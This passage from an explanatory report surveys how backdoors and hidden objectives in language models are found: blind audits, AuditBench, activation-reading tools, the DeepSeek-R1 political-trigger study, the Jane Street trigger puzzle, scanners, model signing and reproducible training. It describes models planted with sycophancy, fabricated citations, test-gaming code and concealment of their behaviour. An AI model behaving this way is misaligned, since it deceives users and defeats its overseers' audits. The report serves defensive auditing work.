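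The objective was also far easier to see than a rare backdoor. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model biases that was active on all 100 short chat prompts, whatever the subject, but on only one of them when the chat format was removed. In one conversation, the model listed law schools and then, in 98% of 50 continuations, urged the user to call the emergency number or to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced this to 6%.

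Knowing the model's objective did not fully explain its behavior. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the support came from features unrelated to reward models. Training had apparently created a separate tendency to add chocolate to recipes.

Other blind audits have been harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that query access alone was not enough to identify those models.

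### Agents repeat the audit

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with language-model agents. The agents found the planted objective when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the Oxford documents, but failed when they had one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that in the successful case the autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

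They developed an alternative, the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector *h* into a short text *z*, and the other turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*(*z*). Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

so the text has to preserve information about the activation. The finished autoencoders reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, and the descriptions often contained false details, such as naming a king whom the prompt never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, particularly if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

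Agents with this tool could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The success rate reportedly rose modestly, from about 3% of runs to about 15%. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

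The layer from which an auditor reads activations also matters. The tool's output mentioned reward models when it was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not when it was trained on one two-thirds of the way through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a relevant feature there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

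### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench tests whether such tools help across many models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it.

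They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The first used example replies that reveal nothing. The second, called KTO, also penalised replies that gave the behaviour away. Together, these choices produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in all.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

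Three of the tools change how the agent queries the model. In text completion, the model continues a text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the reply. The researchers also built versions in which a second language model generates many varied prompts for these tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
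|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The white-box tools also included sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, and two ways of translating activations into words. None did as well as the best tools that only query the model. Averaged over all five white-box tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confession, but stayed at about 34% on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models trained with KTO, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points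 worse than agents that could only chat.

Part of the problem is how the agents used the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, which led agents to follow false leads.

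The behaviour most relevant to our recipient depends on who is asking. These models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents limited to chat rarely discovered this, and no white-box tool helped. Agents given user sampling and generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. In user sampling, the models wrote the user's side of a conversation and produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic, a clue the agents followed up. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models' tendency to reproduce training data.

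Text completion worked much better on models trained on documents than on those trained on conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. An attacker who trains on demonstrations, as most of the backdoor experiments described earlier did, leaves less for text completion to reveal.

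AuditBench is easier than a real audit in several ways. The agents knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and they had ten guesses. They never examined a clean model, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. Many of the behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

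### Words that don't reach the output

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another way to translate activations into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. If *h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub> is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, the method calculates

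*J*<sub>*l*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub>

over 1,000 prompts, all positions *t* and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer *l* alters the vector at the last layer. Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>*l*</sub> and then by the model's output matrix, with a rescaling in between, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts separates words that the model is generally ready to use from effects peculiar to one sentence.

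Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the 25 highest-scoring tokens, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a comparison model without the objective. Neither appeared when they used an older method, which skips the averaged derivative, on the model with the objective.

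They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary requests for code, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high just as the model's reply began, while a clean version showed almost none of these words.

These signals appeared on ordinary prompts, so a recipient could see them without knowing the trigger. The lens also takes few resources to use, since the recipient computes one matrix per layer and needs no training data from the sender. But the researchers knew which words to look for, as with "whale" in the earlier activation comparisons, and an auditor would not know them.

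The programming model gave no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so a backdoor with a narrow trigger might also give no signal on ordinary prompts. Gurnee and colleagues did not test such a backdoor on these models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't describe its trigger in words, even if other methods can detect the trigger.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a general reason to expect some readable working memory in language models. A model that reasons in several steps has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised computations can bypass the part of the activations that their lens reads. A harmful habit reinforced often enough might bypass it too. They also note that the lens can miss ideas with no single-token name,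 and they don't think monitoring with it is enough.

### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues developed OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the experimental models mentioned earlier. After every training step, their software sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in standard models that predicted text equally well.

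The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections, so even in this small circuit a reader would have to examine the other 32 before claiming to know everything those components do.

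Another circuit let the researchers predict errors. The circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that stray opening brackets in a comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were correct, and the long-list error also occurred in standard models of similar capability. Code reviewers reason the same way when they work out from a line of code which unusual input will break it.

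Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They had been unable to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day to interpret. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

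*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of standard models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing standard model. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using small translators to convert activations between them. They could make the standard model favour a different quotation mark by changing the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translating that change. This worked in a four-layer network, and they describe the result as preliminary.

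### Could interpretability make audits reliable?

Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. Gao and colleagues are among the more ambitious, aiming for a full account of the algorithms in a network. They hope to build readable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to learn from them which mechanisms to look for in larger models. They also propose sparse substitutes that cover only narrow subjects such as deception. These could support a formal argument that a system is safe.

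Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took the more cautious view in 2025 that interpretability will be one useful signal among several. Google DeepMind researchers also published negative results on sparse autoencoders that year. The two sides share some premises. In an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, Nanda, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath compared understanding AI models to biology, because both involve complex mechanisms that emerge without anyone designing them.

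The audit results currently favour the cautious view. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in AuditBench and none in the later audit of the hidden objective. Natural language autoencoders helped, but they describe activations without explaining the mechanism, and their descriptions need checking. White-box tools can still make a large difference in individual cases. In one group of AuditBench models that opposed AI regulation, auditors found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words.

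These results don't refute the ambitious view, because none of the auditors had anything close to a complete explanation of the model. The bracket circuit shows that such an explanation can predict untested failures, at least in a tiny part of a small network. Whether this can work for large models depends partly on whether their computations have a compact description. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

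The cautious view also has a problem, because several weak signals add up to strong evidence only if they don't all fail on the same models. In AuditBench, many failed on the same ones. On the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no black-box or white-box tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

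## What has been observed in released models

In a blind audit, the people who planted the behaviour can say whether the auditors found it. For a released model, at most the developer can say this. Outsiders can measure whether certain words in a prompt change what the model does, but even when the change is clear, they can't tell from it whether anyone intended it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

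CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied one sentence in the system message. The sentence described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a client that had no bearing on the task, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers tested 121 versions of the sentence and collected five replies to each combination of task and version, for a total of 30,250. Another language model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. A person also graded 85 of the replies,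 and compared with those grades, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable. Lawfare gives a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the client was a control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports this as an increase of "almost 50%", but the difference is about 8 percentage points, and most of the programs were still not vulnerable.

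The model replied to each version of the sentence 250 times. If the baseline also comes from 250 replies, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 3% of the time. Among 120 altered sentences, that would mean three or four such gaps on average even if none of the additions mattered. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike provides stronger evidence by reporting that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure, but it gives an overall rate for only one of the altered sentences.

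In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, forum user gersonkroiz reported that a small team had tried and failed to replicate CrowdStrike's result. The team compared two of the political additions with a control, using 20 tasks and five replies to each. With 100 replies per version, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only a little over a quarter of the time. The team's grader also rated 85% of the programs as vulnerable when the prompt had no political wording, which left little room for an increase. The team again found no noticeable difference in a second comparison, which used 282 tasks and a conventional code-analysis tool and is stronger, though not decisive, evidence against the effect. The team acknowledged that it lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the design.

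A recipient would have to think of testing Tibet, and would then need about 410 replies with each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Why would the code get worse?

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It thinks the behavior is more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and the association could then carry over into unrelated work. Researchers call this phenomenon *emergent misalignment*.

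The published results fit both explanations, as well as a more mundane one, that unusual wording in the system message makes this model's code less reliable. CrowdStrike included comparison cases, such as clients in the United States and clients run by the Islamic State, but didn't publish their rates. Testing versions of the model from before and after its political training would help to distinguish these explanations, as would access to the training data.

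The evidence for another conditional behaviour is clearer. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They are easier to interpret than the insecure code because the triggered behaviour is obvious and the rules on political content are public. Users can also tell when the model refuses, but they may not notice a flaw in a program it writes.

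### What official evaluators tested

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including three from DeepSeek. It announced the DeepSeek results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure of the three models answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

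CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model, whose weights CAISI downloaded and ran on its own servers. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 mostly refused openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

Hijacking differs from a backdoor. CAISI defines hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email or a website. Anyone who reads the email can see the instructions, but a backdoor's trigger may look harmless because its link to the harmful action is in the weights. A model that resists every known hijacking attack could therefore still have a backdoor. None of the benchmarks described in the GLM-5.2 assessment searches for planted triggers, and neither its summary nor NIST's list of findings on DeepSeek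 states whether the models have any.

The UK AI Security Institute took part in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but in those the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in four models it had backdoored. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights each, and the fourth was a warm-up model with 7 billion. Contestants could download all the weights. Because few people can run a model of about 600 gigabytes, Jane Street also let them query the large models and read their activations online.

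About 100 people entered Jane Street's dormant LLM challenge. Two contestants, tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and Kruger (2026) in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, report the results that Jane Street later announced.

| Model | Trigger and hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π make the model write out the golden ratio in English | about 15 |
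| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life makes the model work out the next board | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Triggers not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid, where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The board had to show live cells as the letter O and dead cells as full stops.

#### Exaggerating the change

Some contestants found the warm-up model's payload before its trigger. They identified the base model, a version of Qwen2.5, and subtracted its weights. They then added the difference back several times over:

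*W*(*α*) = *W*<sub>base</sub> + *α*(*W*<sub>suspect</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub>)

Setting *α* to 1 gives the suspect model, and a higher value exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the contestant saladino93 found that at an *α* of about 5 the model consistently spelled out "one point six one eight" and the following digits. At 10 it produced gibberish. The digits were those of the golden ratio, so saladino93 tried other mathematical constants, and questions about π set off the backdoor. The trigger was looser than Jane Street had intended, so many contestants set it off without knowing the exact digits.

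*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) recovered the same payload by exaggerating the weights, then used a gradient-guided search to find inputs that produced it. The search started from random tokens and arrived at phrases containing "pi".

#### How one contestant found the Game of Life

saladino93 started on model 1 about a month before the deadline, studying its replies and activations without success. On the last day, they subtracted DeepSeek-V3's weights from the model's and found the input direction that the change affected most in each altered matrix. They then ranked tokens by how closely each one matched that direction. In three neighbouring early layers, tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out.

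The contestant gave lists of tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which soon suggested a hypothesis. Claude and ChatGPT did not identify a pattern in similar lists. The test prompt was a board of three short lines. Model 1 counted each cell's live neighbours and printed the correct next board, while model 2 only commented on the shape. Model 1 behaved normally when the words "Solve this:" came before the board, so someone could have tried the right board in the wrong format and missed the backdoor.

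The same approach didn't solve models 2 and 3. Contestants knew which parts of these models to examine, since only certain attention matrices had changed. Kruger counted 485 altered tensors (blocks of weights) among the 90,427 in model 2.

### Wrong answers that passed their tests

Kruger spent six weeks on the puzzle, logged over 5,000 test results and rented clusters of graphics processors. In March, he announced that he had solved all the models. For model 1, he proposed the trigger "Current date: October 2025". With this date in the system message, the model complied with a request to say "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused. Other months did not have this effect. In May, he reported that the official answers did not match his for any of the models. He now thinks he mistook the models' tendency to play along with a role for a backdoor.

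His weight analysis had flagged full stops and the letter O, but he discarded them as noise because they are common, and kept "October". Khilar's comparison with clean fine-tunes addresses this problem, although making several clean fine-tunes of a 671-billion-weight model is expensive.

In the work by zxsimon, the pair found a strange output that each large model seemed prone to repeat, then searched for inputs that caused it. They also ran controls, swapping outputs between models and trying the original DeepSeek-V3. The search failed in both cases, which made the findings look specific to each model. However, their answer for model 1 was still wrong, and they had exaggerated the large models' weights, so this method doesn't reliably reveal a payload.

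tushard's mistake bears directly on the DeepSeek-R1 results. When the system message for model 1 contained "Current year: 2025.", the model wrote a login function that compared passwords as plain text. Without the message, it used a scrambled form. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also led to plain text, but 2026 did not, and removing the colon restored the safer version. This looks very much like the insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, yet Jane Street had planted something else. A repeatable link between harmless words and insecure code can therefore exist even if nobody planted that link. tushard used only one programming task, so the result says nothing about how common such links are.

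These contestants had advantages over an ordinary recipient, because they knew that every model had a backdoor and could identify the clean originals. But many worked in their spare time, so a professional team might do better. A later contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, hides one live trigger among seven models, five of which are decoys. Its organisers say that every published scanner they could run on a language model missed the trigger, and that some ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers chose the backdoor themselves and benefit if it is hard to find, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

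### How much does the absence of known cases prove?

No widely used open model is publicly known to have been deliberately poisoned. How strongly this suggests that none has been poisoned depends on how likely people would have been to notice.

Suppose that people have searched *n* models and found nothing, and that a search detects an existing backdoor with probability *q*. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the share of poisoned models of about

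3/(*nq*)

If searches of 50 widely used models found no backdoors, and such searches succeed one time in three, as the contestants collectively did with Jane Street's large models, the limit is 18%. If they succeed one time in 20, the formula gives more than 100%, so the clean record rules out nothing. Clean results on all 50 from Microsoft's scanner, at its 88% detection rate, would lower the limit to about 7%, but only for backdoors like those in the scanner's main experiment. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that the cheap fine-tuning behind most test backdoors is unrealistic, and that a model attacked this way would be unlikely to go into production. If that is right, detection rates from such tests are weak evidence of how often backdoors in popular models would be found.

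For a single model, a one-in-three chance of detection would reduce an initial suspicion of 1% to 0.67%.

For a poisoning to become publicly known, someone must detect the behaviour and also show that it was deliberate, which is rarely possible from the weights alone. CrowdStrike found a conditional behaviour with a plausible political motive but could not tell whether anyone had intended it. Some natural trojans would raise the same doubt. The number of known poisonings could therefore stay at zero even if investigators had already found one.

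The clean record is evidence against crude backdoors. Popular models answer enormous numbers of prompts, so someone would probably have noticed a payload that appeared often and caused obvious harm. Deliberate poisoning by a major developer also seems likely to be rare, since the published file remains available as evidence and discovery would ruin the developer's reputation. But this is an argument about motive, and it applies much less to an anonymous account that shares a modified copy.

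### Scrutiny of open and closed models

Releasing a model's weights at least lets outsiders examine it, as the cases above show. CrowdStrike could attribute the refusals to the weights because it ran the model without outside filters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and warns that tests through a company's online service may give different results. In the Jane Street puzzle, saladino93 found nothing in a month of sending queries and reading activations, then solved model 1 in a day using the weights.

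People who use a closed model through an online service usually can't see its weights or activations, and the provider can change the model without telling them. A downloaded weight file stays the same, so someone can examine it again when better tools appear. Its owner can also keep using the version that was tested, so the test results stay relevant for longer.

The developer of a closed model can inspect the training data and limit who can alter the weights, although customers have to trust the developer to do so. With open weights, anyone can add a backdoor to a copy and publish it under a similar name.

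Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a result, as models 2 and 3 showed. To succeed with model 1, saladino93 needed the original DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

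## What a set of checks adds up to for one downloaded model

Few recipients can spend a month on one model, as some Jane Street contestants did. A more typical user runs a scanner, checks where the file came from, and decides what the model may do on their systems. How much assurance these steps give depends on what each can detect and whether they fail on the same models.

### One clean scan

Suppose the user puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and runs Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in text the model has memorised. In the main experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

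Among 100,000 downloads with a 1% rate of backdoors, 1,000 have one. If the scanner misses five in 41, about 122 of these pass. All 99,000 clean models pass too, if there are no false alarms. The chance that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is therefore

122 / (122 + 99,000) ≈ 0.12%

This holds only if the backdoor is the same kind as in the experiment, where every model had the same trigger and payload. If the attacker used a kind that the scanner never detects, a backdoored model passes as often as a clean one, and the chance stays at 1%.

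The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of downloadable models have backdoors. A clean result divides the odds by about eight whatever the starting point, so 10% would become 1.3% and 0.1% would become 0.012%. The scanner's detection rate also varies with the base model. It found only four of six backdoors in the smallest DeepSeek models, and at that rate a clean result would lower 1% only to 0.34%.

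### One alarm

If the scanner really never flagged a clean model, an alarm would be proof. But by the exact version of the rule of three, 13 clean models without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate *f* for which (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup> = 0.05, or about 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 20,400 of the 99,000 clean models, along with 878 of the 1,000 backdoored ones:

878 / (878 + 20,400) ≈ 4%

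So an alarm might raise the chance only from 1% to 4%. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, an alarm would raise the chance to 47%, but showing that the rate is that low would take testing about 300 clean models without an alarm. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate hardly affects the chance after a clean result, which would be 0.15% instead of 0.12%.

When the scanner raises an alarm, it also returns the phrase that caused it, so the user can put that phrase in front of their own prompts and read the replies. If the model then answers every question with "I hate you", the false-alarm rate no longer matters. But if the phrase is about becoming a doctor in biology and only makes the replies more alike, the user has learned little about whether the model was tampered with.

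### Why three clean scans are not three times as good

A user might run three scanners that each find 36 of 41 backdoored models. Multiplying the three miss rates gives (5/41)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.18%, which would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.0018%. This assumes that each scanner's chance of missing a backdoor is the same whether or not the others have missed it. The correct formula for two scanners is

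P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

To measure the last factor, researchers need backdoored models that the first scanner missed, and the main experiment produced only five.

The table shows what happens if some backdoors are of a kind that none of the scanners can detect. It assumes a starting chance of 1%, no false alarms, and scanners that fail independently on the backdoors they can detect.

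| Share of possible backdoors that are of the tested kind | After one clean scan | After three clean scans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12% | 0.0018% |
| Half | 0.56% | 0.50% |
| One in ten | 0.91% | 0.90% |
| None | 1% | 1% |

The second and third scans add almost nothing unless nearly all possible backdoors are of the tested kind. Nobody can measure the share that are, because it depends on which backdoors attackers choose, and an attacker who knows the scanners will try to use one they all miss.

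Some evidence suggests that scanners do poorly on the same models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan tries to teach a model a practice backdoor through examples in the prompt, on the theory that backdoored models learn it more readily. It had to be given the payload to detect anything. All three methods did worst on the smallest DeepSeek models, where ICLScan detected none of the backdoored ones. The published rates are for groups of models, so they don't show whether the scanners missed the same individual models.

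Checks that rely on different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together, because they fail for different reasons. A scanner can miss an unusual trigger, while evidence about a file's origin can mislead if the model's maker was dishonest.

### Who released the file

A hash on a download page offers limited protection, because an attacker who can replace the file there can often replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires the publisher's secret key.

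*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The publisher lists every file in the release with its hash, including the weights and settings, and signs the list. If anyone changes a file afterwards, its hash no longer matches the list.

A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key released these files and that nobody has altered them since. The user still has to know whose key it is, because the format also accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves. The signature is no evidence of how the model behaves, since a publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. The developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, warn that properly signed software may still have a backdoor if a developer was malicious, was coerced or had a compromised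 laptop.

Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and proposed adding SLSA, a standard for signed records of a file's inputs and build process. Maruseac and colleagues also plan to let publishers include details such as the sources of the training data. These records can still contain false claims, but the signature makes them traceable to the signer.

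Signatures also protect only people who check them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but users still have to check the signatures manually when they download a model.

Evidence of where the model came from belongs in the starting estimate of the calculation above. A user might reasonably start at 0.1% for a signed release from a well-known developer and at 5% for an anonymous upload, though these figures would also be judgments.

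### When the signed file is not the file in use

People often run a *quantised* model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits, commonly four, to save memory. A third party usually does the rounding, so the developer's signature does not cover the file they run.

A user could check the quantised file by repeating the conversion and comparing the results bit for bit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. By comparison, volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, and get identical files.

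The missing information was often minor. Using only the published descriptions, Liu and Tsai reproduced one of eight files from four repositories. They reproduced seven after working out how many bits the publisher had used for each block of weights and whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps. Merging changes the rounding, which can change the stored weights. Turning it off with a compiler option made the results agree across two types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested.

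When honest conversions differ, a mismatch does not prove tampering. Liu and Tsai used a statistical test to try to separate harmless differences from deliberate ones, but it did not detect a targeted change to the table of token vectors. An honest conversion may also preserve a backdoor in the original weights, in which case repeating the conversion will reproduce it.

### Wheeler's answer to Thompson

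The best-known defence against Thompson's compiler, whose backdoor was missing from its source code, also relies on rebuilding. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler (2010) developed it in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method requires the suspect compiler's binary A, the source code it supposedly came from, and a second compiler T.

1. Compile the source with A. The result should be identical to A, since A is supposed to be the compiled form of this source. Thompson's compiler would pass this test, so it only shows that the compiler can reproduce itself.
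2. Compile the source with T. The result, B, normally consists of different bytes from A because T generates different machine code. But it should do what the source prescribes.
3. Compile the source again, this time with B. Since B follows the source, the result should be identical to A.

If A contains a backdoor that is not in the source, the result of the third step won't contain it, and the comparison will fail. Even a malicious T is good enough unless its own backdoor affects this compilation. To avoid detection, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, but the defender can choose T after the attack or write it themselves. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler he had deliberately corrupted.

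A match shows that reviewers can read the source code instead of the binary, but they still have to read it. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that quietly added code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. The method would typically not detect this.

Here too, checks add less confidence when they depend on each other. GNU Mes developers had their small compiler rebuilt on three operating systems, with identical results. Wheeler considers the added confidence limited because all three used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

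### Retraining a model

Training a model corresponds to compiling a program, so flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* proposes retraining from documented data as the equivalent of Wheeler's method. An independent group would repeat the training and compare the two sets of weights bit for bit.

This is harder with retraining, which has no equivalent of Wheeler's second compilation to remove the effect of T generating different machine code. Two different computer systems must produce exactly the same weights directly.

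Repeated training runs usually don't produce identical weights, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, and the differences build up during training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs differing only in these small effects can produce meaningfully different models.

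Engineers are making progress on this problem. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose training steps can all be reproduced bit for bit on several types of processor. Its developers released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that lets anyone repeat any step on ordinary hardware. Making the training reproducible slowed the main matrix multiplications to several times the duration of a standard version. The arithmetic library is also proprietary, so anyone who repeats a step with it has to trust it. *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical training on AMD and NVIDIA processors, often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

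#### Checking part of a training run

Even when training is perfectly reproducible, a full check takes about as much computing as the original training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes checking only a sample. The developer saves checkpoints during training, combines hashes of these and of the training records into a single hash, and signs it. The checker then picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random and reruns them. The developer can't alter the records after learning which segments were picked, because they would no longer match the signed hash.

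If a dishonest developer has falsified *a* of *m* segments and the checker repeats *v* of them, the falsification goes unnoticed with a probability of about

(1 − *a*/*m*)<sup>*v*</sup>

If five of 2,500 training segments are false, a checker who repeats 50 segments will miss all five about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the checker would have to repeat about 45% of the training. If only one segment is false, they would have to repeat 95%. Berghoff points out that one false segment may be enough for an attacker, who can fit many extra training steps into it and lie about their number.

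Checking a fine-tune is much more practical. If the sender provides the data, the program and the random seed, someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known model could repeat just the modification, which may take hours instead of months. That would test the step where an unfamiliar sender could have added a backdoor.

#### What a matching result leaves open

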